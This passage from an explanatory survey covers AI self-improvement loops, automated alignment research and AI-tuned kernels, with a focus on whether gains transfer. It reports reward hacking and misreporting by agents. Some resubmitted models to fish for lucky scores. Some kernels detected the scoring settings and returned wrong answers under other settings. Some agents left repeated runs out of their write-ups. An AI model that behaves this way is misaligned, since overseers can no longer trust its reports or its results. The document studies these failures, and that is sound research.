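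Every code-writing prompt in AIDE85 includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. This may be one cause of the fall in reward hacking. The loop never measured hacking, but it did reward agents whose solutions scored well on private data, and the reminder could improve those scores as well as reduce hacking.

### Why the gains may have carried over

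Of the design choices, the private score has the most direct evidence behind it. About a quarter of the rewrites that were graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so the loop could have accepted many of them if it had used that score to decide. Some may have been real improvements that scored badly on the private data by chance, but a large share would probably have been false promotions.

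The fixed budget also kept the improver from raising its grade by spending more. The improver repeatedly proposed ensembles, which combine several answers from the language model, and the loop rejected all of them. In its analyses, the improver noted that the extra calls used up money that could have paid for more search. On three of the four outside benchmarks, the initial agent did worse than the evolved one with the same number of dollars to spend. This answers an objection to many evolved harnesses, that the initial harness would do as well if it were given extra attempts.

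Variety probably helped too, because a trick that works only in machine-learning competitions raises an average over three families only a little. Xu's harness, which evolved on five benchmarks at once, also improved on held-out tasks, whereas the harnesses that Xia and colleagues evolved on legal work alone mostly did not help with other office work. Running each task several times reduced the noise in every comparison, and 99 candidates is few by FunSearch's standards.

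These explanations are plausible guesses, because Srikanth and colleagues did not run the loop without the private score, the budget or the mixture of tasks. The initial agent's faults may matter just as much. Fixing endless prompts and a search that never left its first good idea was bound to improve performance on almost any task. A loop that starts from a better agent would have fewer such faults to fix.

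### The ignition test

AIDEhuman was the improver throughout the main run. The accepted rewrites changed the agent that did the tasks, but not how AIDEhuman wrote its next proposal. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted version becomes the code that the next round edits. FunSearch is also recursive in that sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey, uses a stricter standard, which requires gains to strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimization is not enough to meet it.

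Srikanth and colleagues tested this stronger property in what they call the ignition test. The premise is that self-improvement can accelerate only if an evolved agent is a better improver than the agent that produced it. They started six new 50-step runs from AIDE47. In three, AIDE47 was also the improver, so it began by rewriting a copy of its own code. In the other three, AIDEhuman was the improver, as before.

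The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE47 as the improver and 0.782 with AIDEhuman. The runs with AIDE47 got close to their final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for AIDEhuman. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive on both final grade and speed.

Three runs per improver can reveal only a large difference. Suppose final grades vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.008. With so few runs, the difference would have to exceed about 0.02, more than a quarter of the gain in the main run, to be distinguishable from chance variation.

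There may also have been little left to gain. With AIDEhuman as the improver, the main run went on from AIDE47 to a grade of 0.778, so that run and both averages ended close to 0.78. If the tasks, the budget or Gemini 3 Flash limited grades to about that level, a better improver would reach it sooner but finish no higher. Speed would then be the fairer measure, and it favors AIDE47, but a difference between two averages of three noisy runs is weak evidence.

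The test also lacks a comparison with the initial agent as improver. AIDE47 may be much better at improving agents than the initial agent was and still only equal AIDEhuman. Evolution would then have strengthened the improver, as the recursive argument requires, but this experiment could not have detected it. Finally, the improver stayed the same within each run, so even in the runs with AIDE47, newly accepted versions did not take over the rewriting.

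AIDE47 did the job without an obvious loss of quality. The learned optimizer VeLO failed a similar test, since it trained new learned optimizers less well than tuned Adam did. But there is no sign yet of compounding gains, and Weco seems to agree. In July, as Noqta reports, the company wrote that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

### The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines

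A family of coding agents goes further than AIDE² by having the evolved agent do the rewriting. These agents are named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced them with test scores.

The system starts with a simple agent that has a command line and a file editor. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favoring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studies records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The archive keeps every version that can still edit code, including mediocre ones, because better agents may descend from them.

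Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison that the ignition test lacks. In one version of their experiment, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements never reached the improver. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is some of the best evidence that recursion helps, but the scores came from the tuning tasks. The fixed improver was also very basic, so better editing tools would probably help it. AIDEhuman started as a much stronger improver, which may be why AIDE² showed no such difference.

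The Darwin machine's gains shrank on new tasks from the same benchmark. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks from the coding benchmark Polyglot that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of 225, which includes those 50. If the agent did equally well on the 50 tasks in both evaluations, its gain on the other 175 was about 14 points, a transfer ratio of 0.6. A cheaper successor, described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), used a language model to compare proposed changes before testing them. It showed a similar loss, gaining 22 points on 50 Polyglot tasks and about 11 on the full set.

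Results on other benchmarks are more varied. The Huxley Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by how well all of that agent's descendants have done. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this system by changing the evidence used for each edit. The agent can study two of its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another branch, instead of studying one failed attempt. The table shows gains in percentage points. The SWE-bench tests use different versions of the benchmark, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

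| System | Tuned on | Gain there | Tested on | Gain there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified | 30.0 | Polyglot | 14.7 | 0.49 |
| Darwin | Polyglot | 24.0 | SWE-bench Verified | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| Huxley | Polyglot | 27.1 | SWE-bench Pro | −3.4 | −0.13 |
| Huxley | Polyglot | 27.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| Mendel | Polyglot | 42.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 10.0 | 0.24 |
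| Mendel | Polyglot | 42.4 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 13.3 | 0.31 |

Most of these gains are positive, but all are much smaller than on the tuning benchmark. The direction of transfer also matters, because Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, whereas SWE-bench tasks require finding and repairing faults in large projects. An agent that has learned to handle large projects may have habits that help with small ones, and the reverse seems less likely.

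Fu and colleagues suggest that the Huxley machine's gains transferred poorly because it tests each agent on a random selection of tasks, so an agent that happens to get easy ones looks better than it is. Fu and colleagues instead gave every agent the same tasks. Random selection can't be the whole explanation, because the Mendel machine also samples tasks at random, though it favors tasks that some agent has already failed, and its gains transferred better. The difference between the two machines may be partly luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs and relied on 60-task subsets, and on a subset of that size, the Huxley agent's loss on SWE-bench Pro amounts to two tasks.

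## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AIDE² and the Gödel machines changed the code around a language model but not its weights. In two studies from 2026, Anthropic researchers had agents running on the company's Claude models invent methods for changing the weights. These agents worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, while other agents edit training code to make it faster or cheaper. In the April study, the agents tried to improve the score on a single task. In the August study, they had to improve several benchmarks at once, and the researchers tested the results on benchmarks the agents never saw.

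### Weak-to-strong supervision

People train today's models partly by judging their answers, which will get harder if models become better than people at the tasks being judged. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the person. The weak model, called the teacher, labels training examples and makes many mistakes. A stronger model, the student, then trains on those labels. The student may copy the mistakes, or what it learned in earlier training may let it do better than the teacher.

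The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s_{\text{student}}-s_{\text{teacher}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}}-s_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{student}}$ is the student's accuracy after training with the teacher's help, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels instead. For example, if the accuracies are 60% for the teacher, 75% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is negative if the student ends up less accurate than its teacher.

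In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student had four billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each agent began with a different, vaguely worded research direction. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR but hid the correct labels.

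Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 comes from test data, but it is a tuning score because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Some agents also raised the score without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not predicted. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. The lead over the human-tuned methods is probably much too large to be luck, but only testing on new tasks could show how much of it generalizes.

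### Transfer to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers had held out two other tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions are correct and judging whether code is correct. They tried two of the agents' methods on both, retuning only the settings. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. With the teacher's accuracy as the starting point, those are transfer ratios of 0.97 and 0.48. The score on code was still double that of the best human-tuned method. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

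That method failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's judgments before any training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. More chat examples could not have exposed this weakness.

The researchers excluded mathematics and code from the search because agents had found patterns in both datasets that revealed the correct labels. Each dataset also had a second test set with different material, such as harder programming problems. Methods that exploited the patterns also did well on these second sets, much as a rule about where units appear works on every question in OfficeQA. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several datasets and testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

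The hardest test was on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The announcement describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as EM posterior labelling, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
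2. Estimate how reliable the teacher's label is for each example, from signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule. With $y$ for the true label, $w$ for the teacher's label and $x$ for the example,

$$P(y\mid w,x)\propto P(w\mid y,x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

4. Train the student on these probabilities, then repeat steps 2 to 4 once with the trained student's predictions in place of its earlier ones.

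The best version gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues trace the failure to step 1. On the production data, the base model had almost no preference between the two replies, so $P(y\mid x)$ stayed near one half and contained little information for correcting the teacher's labels. They suspect this happened because the model had to answer with a single letter. Letting it reason first might have produced a clearer preference, but they did not try this.

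They also draw the broader lesson that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. One trial of one method is weak evidence for that, but it matches the failure on code. In both cases, the method depended on the student's untrained judgments and stopped working where those judgments were poor.

### Ten alignment failures, several benchmarks each

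*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, applied the recommendation to search on several datasets. The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behavior that have public benchmarks, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model processes) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because of a trick in its wording).

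Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was a program that trained a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not use answers from a stronger model or any benchmark data, and a separate Claude model checked their code for violations before it ran.

The score for each failure came from three to five benchmarks. On benchmark $b$, a method closes a share $c_b$ of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, as in the SelfImprove-Bench index.

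The agents maximized the geometric mean of these fractions over the $m$ benchmarks:

$$G=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{m}c_b\Big)^{1/m}$$

The score is a geometric mean, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores about 20%, although its ordinary average is about 60%. This makes it hard to score well by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark.

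Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. These methods also beat the best proposals from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison was unequal because the people had up to eight hours per idea and could not test or revise it. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' result is biased upward because it was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

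### Hidden benchmarks, larger models and audits

Each failure also had a hidden benchmark. For power seeking, it was new games from a collection of text adventures the agents were already optimizing on. Other hidden benchmarks differed more from what the agents optimized on. For example, the prompt-injection agents optimized on attacks in ordinary text, while their hidden benchmark tested a model using tools.

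The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, that would happen about once in a thousand tries. This result is strong evidence that gains carried over, though it gives little indication of their size.

The researchers then applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, some from a different developer, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted. For this test, though, they had picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark. Each larger model needed its own training run, so a lucky score on the small model could not carry over, but the choice still favored methods that suited that benchmark.

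The cleanest evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool that the researchers did not use to select any of these methods. One language model generates conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior, and a judge model rates the target's worst behavior from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length, and the same was true of the larger models.

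For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the rankings. The table gives the average Petri scores.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a bottom-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

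Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. On deception, the top method did no better than the median one. Scores for the LABS formulas in solver tuning followed a similar pattern, separating good settings from bad ones but not from slightly better ones. Four methods per failure are too few to tell whether progress stopped or just became too slow to measure.

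Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher one. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved this kind of resubmission. One of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, but none became a reported result.

### What the capability checks missed

A model can become safer in ways that make it less useful, so the researchers tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the confidence interval for any of the three scores lay entirely below the untrained model's.

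This check could detect only large losses. Each test had 200 or 300 questions, so a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the method failed. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is within its own margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are very unlikely to be chance, so the methods that improved safety probably also made models worse at following instructions.

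A larger test would detect smaller losses, but only in the abilities the researchers thought to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have harmed other abilities.

### One benchmark instead of several

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection search using only one benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap (transfer ratios of −0.17 and 0.03), so it made the model worse on one and barely changed it on the other.

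The result of one search could have been bad luck, so they ran a larger experiment on jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents trained the same model, Phi-4-mini, and each team optimized for a different benchmark. The teams scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

The researchers then tested each team's winner on three measures that its team had not optimized. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero for every team, with one measure rising and two falling. One of the three was the share of harmless requests the model answers, which can easily fall when a model becomes safer, so the average may mask some improvement in safety. But because two measures fell, the score on at least one of the two unfamiliar jailbreak benchmarks must have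 worsened.

In the main jailbreak search, agents trained the same model on parts of both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the winner improved on the hidden benchmark, StrongREJECT. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that a varied tuning set makes gains transfer. The single-benchmark teams had eight agents instead of five, so the comparison is not exact, but their larger size does not obviously explain their worse transfer.

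If each benchmark counts as one instance, the teams that used a single benchmark tuned on one instance, however many questions it contained. Adding questions to that benchmark would probably not have helped, just as extra seeds could not make up for too few instances in solver tuning.

A method found by searching on one task can work on others. The best method from the April study was found on a single chat task and worked almost as well on mathematics. Chen and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on which benchmark the agents optimize, and that it is hard to know in advance which benchmark will produce methods that transfer. They recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

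Adding more jailbreak benchmarks can't fix every flaw in the score, however, because a model that refuses every request does perfectly on all of them. In the StrongREJECT search, methods that failed a separate check on harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. Rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

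The same problem appeared in a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, a larger model, in which agents tried to fix ten failures at once. The highest-scoring candidate reached 48.0, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable candidate scored 21.6 and barely met the limit on refusals.

### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The August researchers also returned to Anthropic's own models, where the April method had failed. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. A checkpoint is a copy saved during training, and this one had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. To save time, the researchers limited the agent to creating training data, so it could not change the training method.

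In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. Chen and colleagues report that the best solution closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect audit score across all ten failures, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The best solution used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but the production procedure presumably has to cover much more than ten behaviors.

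The 65% is also a tuning score, because the agent was now optimizing against Petri, which had been an independent test of the small models. It is the best of more than 50 noisy scores, and it may also reflect any systematic fault in the audit. The real gap between this model and the released one is therefore probably wider than 7 points.

This result does not reverse the failure on Sonnet 4, because the agent's solution did not have to transfer to a new model. In April, agents developed a method on a model with four billion weights, and the researchers then applied it to Sonnet 4, a much larger model. In August, the agent searched on the Opus checkpoint itself. The August tests of transfer used open models with at most about 14 billion weights.

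The August study also differed from the April one in that its agents ran on a newer Claude model, trained different target models for a different purpose, and worked under stricter rules. Any of these changes could have improved transfer, so the case for using several benchmarks rests on the single-benchmark experiments, not on the contrast between April and August. Neither study completed the loop of recursive self-improvement, because none of the models the agents trained went on to do the research.

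Both studies also chose problems with a clear numerical score, which much alignment research lacks. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that in research without such a score, optimization will leave mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to that kind of research.

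A few small trials outside Anthropic support this concern. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the research group Arcadia Impact describes asking a team of Claude agents to gather evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents were mostly resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score. In the group's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could not raise it any further, they devised harder tests of their own and used those to improve their work.

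## AI tuning of AI training and inference code

Anthropic's agents changed training methods to make models safer. Other agents edit the code that trains a model or runs it after training (inference) to make that code faster or cheaper. Progress is easier to measure here because timing the new code shows whether it is faster. Google already uses several changes that an AI system found this way.

Overfitting is sometimes harmless in this work. Much of the work concerns kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A company may run a kernel billions of times on matrices of the same shape. If an agent makes the kernel faster for that shape and slower for all others, the company loses nothing. Here the instance distribution $D$ contains a single instance, so the tuning score $\hat J$ equals the true cost $J$, apart from timing noise.

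When tuning uses a proxy for a larger job, such as a short training run of a small model, a change can improve results on the proxy without helping the full run. This happened in the search that produced the Lion optimizer.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, and it can evolve whole programs instead of a single function. The paper *AlphaEvolve* reports these changes to Google's own systems:

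| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center scheduling | Recovers 0.7% of all computing resources | Recent workloads the search had not used, then measurements across all data centers |
| A kernel for training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Half of the matrix shapes held out |
| Attention code for running one model | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Random inputs, then review by human experts |

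Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half of its processor is idle, so that capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the machines with room for a job. Write $c$ for the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ for the share of its free memory. The function it found is

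$$-\Big(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\Big)$$

The sum of the two fractions is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the function avoids using up one resource while the other sits idle. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would take 20% of both its processor and its memory, and −5.8 if the job would take 10% of the processor and 50% of the memory.

This is two-dimensional bin packing, a close relative of the problem on which FunSearch's functions did so badly with unfamiliar items. But AlphaEvolve tuned its function on a simulator that ran past workloads from Google's data centers, and Google planned to use the function on similar workloads. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. The function had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, which is a longer test on new instances than almost any other automatically designed heuristic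 has had.

The Gemini kernel splits large matrix multiplications into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, so engineers want a rule that picks a good size for any shape. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule using running times measured on real chips, for matrix shapes that Google's engineers had used. The rule cannot cause wrong answers, because it only changes how the kernel divides the work. The 23% speedup is an average over all the kernels, and the paper gives no separate figure for the held-out shapes, so a transfer ratio cannot be calculated.

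A 23% gain on the kernel became a 1% gain in training time, but this drop has nothing to do with overfitting. If a kernel takes up a share $f$ of the running time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole program becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law. *AutoKernel* (2026) gives the example of a kernel that takes 60% of the running time. Making it 1.5 times as fast makes the whole program 1.25 times as fast. For a kernel that takes 5%, the same improvement speeds up the program by less than 2%. Google's figures imply that its kernel accounted for roughly 5% of Gemini's training time.

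The attention code is the clearest case of fitting the job itself. Attention is the central operation in a transformer, and AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output for one configuration of one heavily used model. The paper does not claim a gain for other configurations. The main risk was a rare wrong answer that tests on random inputs would miss, so human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

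Some later results are much larger. Google DeepMind's May 2026 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and that Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up both training and inference about fourfold for its models of forces between atoms. These results are weaker evidence than the 1% gain for Gemini, because the announcement doesn't explain how anyone tested them or how good the original code was, and a company naturally picks its best cases for such a list.

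AlphaEvolve's users have also seen gains shrink on held-out data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search over about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers typically began with a small run, worked out why the held-out results lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimizing, and then started a larger run. They also scored each design with several seeds to reduce noise. This approach is sensible, but each time the researchers use the held-out results to correct the search, those results become a little less independent of it.

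### Kernels that are fast only in isolation

Google measured how its kernel affected Gemini's whole training run. Most benchmarks for AI-written kernels time each kernel separately, so the timing is a proxy for the speed of the model that will use the kernel.

*FastKernels* (2026) tested that proxy by running kernels written by five AI agents inside the models they were meant for. Kernels that were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation made the whole model at most 1.25 times as fast, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. The isolated scores also ranked the agents wrongly. Claude Code matched or beat an agent called KDA at every level in isolation, but KDA scored three times as high when the kernels ran inside full models. These tests covered inference, so they don't show how much kernel gains shrink in training.

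Amdahl's law explains part of the loss. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured where seven real programs spend their time. Transformers spent 80% to 86% of it in matrix multiplication and attention routines that experts had already optimized. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimate that AI-written kernels would realistically save about 1% of total running time, and even less for larger models. This estimate assumes AI can't improve the experts' routines. But AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel 32% faster, so the limit may not hold for a system with enough time to work on one configuration.

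The projected saving is larger for recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or videos, where AI-written kernels could affect 58.2% of the running time. AI-written kernels beat the standard ones on 41.7% of test problems, and the median winner was 1.552 times as fast, which saves 35.6% of a kernel's time. Multiplying the three percentages gives the projected saving of 8.63%. This calculation treats the running time as if it were spread over many kernels, of which 41.7% would improve. But a single kernel accounts for most of that 58.2%, so the saving depends mostly on whether AI can speed up that kernel.

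A weak baseline can also create gains that disappear in use. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) retested seven language models on KernelBench, a popular set of kernel problems that compares each kernel with PyTorch, a machine learning library. When PyTorch could use TF32, a faster number format, and the kernels had to pass hidden tests, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's, and none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average. Only a few kernels failed the hidden tests, so the stronger baseline probably accounts for most of the drop. More held-out problems would not have revealed the weak baseline, because it made the comparison unfair on every problem.

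Other kernels did overfit. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models improve kernels for scientific computing and cryptography. A loop kept one version of each kernel and replaced it whenever a change scored better. Of 53 kernels that won under the settings used for scoring, 16 lost their advantage under held-out settings. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, but some winning kernels checked whether the settings matched those used for scoring. If so, they ran highly tuned code. Otherwise they ran slow code or returned wrong answers without warning.

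A fast path for one setting is a fault here because the scored settings were meant to represent others. It would be good engineering for a company that only ever uses that setting, but a silent wrong answer is dangerous in any case. Gallego recommends testing both speed and correctness under held-out settings. The settings should also come from a range too large to list, since a program can include a separate fast path for each item on a short list.

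Changing the chip can undo a gain too. *KernelBenchX* (2026) found that 18% of correct AI-written kernels were slower than PyTorch on Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 76% on its L20. *KernelShift* (2026) found better results on Arm processors. For well-established types of instructions, the stronger agents wrote kernels that matched or beat production kernels and made two complete language models faster. These agents struggled with SME2, a newer set of instructions that requires a different style of programming, though that finding is based on only 20 kernels.

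A direct remedy is to score the whole model. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, 2026) assembles the new kernels into a complete model and accepts the result only if the model runs at least 3% faster. *LLM4LLM* (2026) inserts each candidate into real model code and judges it by the model's response time. Each test takes longer, but it measures the speedup users will get, at least on the same model and chip. Testing the whole model is practical for inference, where one run is short, but rarely for training.

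### Autoresearch: from 12 layers to 24

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent improves the code that trains a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains a model for up to five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss on validation text falls. It starts the next trial from the improved code.

Karpathy let it work for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied the kept changes to a 24-layer model and measured how long the model took to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand and was surprised that it could still be improved so much.

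Because the 700 trials reused the same validation set, some of the 20 changes may have scored well by chance or suited that particular text. The calculation that gave 4.2 lucky acceptances for 99 worthless rewrites gives about 6 for 700. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all 20 changes, but it could explain several.

The test on the larger model answers much of this objection because it used a different measure. According to a guide on Mintlify, a site for software documentation, the speed contest requires a model to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a collection of separate tasks. Fitting the quirks of the validation text would not have helped much on those tasks. The run was also more than 20 times as long as the agent's trials, and the model had twice as many layers. The contest also has a rule against overfitting to model size, which requires changes to be general enough to work at different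 depths.

The result is somewhat uncertain because CORE scores can be noisy, according to the guide. Karpathy also tested the 20 changes together, so the 11% gain doesn't show how many of them helped. The agent's changes lowered the loss on the small model and shortened training time on the larger one, so these results can't be used to calculate what fraction of the gain transferred.

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the time fell again, to 1.65 hours. This round included some changes to the network's design. Critics had argued that a conventional tuner could have found most of the first round's changes faster, since many adjusted settings such as the learning rate. If so, the first round was closer to what SMAC does for a SAT solver than to research, but the gain in speed was just as useful.

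Results at much larger scale are unknown. Fortune (2026) notes that even the 24-layer model was fairly small, and the advantages of hand-designed optimizers such as Muon tend to shrink as models grow. A planned task in OpenRSI, a project to build a benchmark for AI research agents, would use models with 550 million to 2.5 billion weights. Each run would take 18,432 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. This test would be much more informative about commercial training.

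### Epoch AI's test of finding a new method

Human researchers sometimes find a single idea that helps more than many small adjustments. In a similar contest to train a small language model quickly, introducing Muon alone cut the time by 21%. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could find a new training method comparable in quality to one people had recently published.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Epoch AI gave each model a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a better one, without internet access. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which neither model had seen.

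*Test-Time Self-Distillation* describes how SDPO trains a model using feedback on its failed attempts at a task, such as error messages. The model can better predict what to write when it sees this feedback, and SDPO trains it to make similar predictions without the feedback. This provides much more information than a mark of right or wrong.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and at equal training times it achieved 15% of the gain. Sol's method appeared to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

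Both agents overstated their results. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs hoping for a lucky score, much as some of Anthropic's agents had resubmitted the same model. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Epoch AI's researchers had to check everything before they could tell how little the agents had achieved.

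Newer models that already knew about SDPO did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed. So coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. However, the test used only one human method, which had already worked. Many human projects with the same computing budget would also have failed to match it.

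The low scores are mainly evidence of a failure to find a good method rather than of overfitting. Fable 5's method had no gain that could shrink on new problems, so a transfer ratio would be meaningless. More varied tests or fresh validation data can stop a loop from accepting a bad method, but finding a better one would take better ideas, more skill in carrying them out, or a longer search.

The repeated runs added lucky selection, which hid the failure. With honest scoring, developers can see that a search has stalled.

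## What happens when one benchmark is reused every round

The agents that repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test knew they were inflating their scores. Using the same benchmark in every round to decide what to keep can inflate a self-improvement loop's scores even when no agent intends it. Loops typically reuse a benchmark this way because good test tasks are scarce.

An ordinary significance test calculates how often a candidate with no real advantage would score this well by luck. The result is correct only if the test data played no part in designing the candidate. In a loop, this condition fails after the first round because the proposer bases new candidates on earlier ones that scored well.

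In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separate this problem from two more familiar ones. Picking the best of several candidates favors those that scored well by luck, and testing over many rounds makes a lucky score more likely. Both would happen even with fresh tasks in every round, and a standard correction deals with them by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. But the correction assumes that each candidate is independent of the test data, so its guarantee fails once later candidates build on earlier scores on the same tasks.

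### How noise can score 63%

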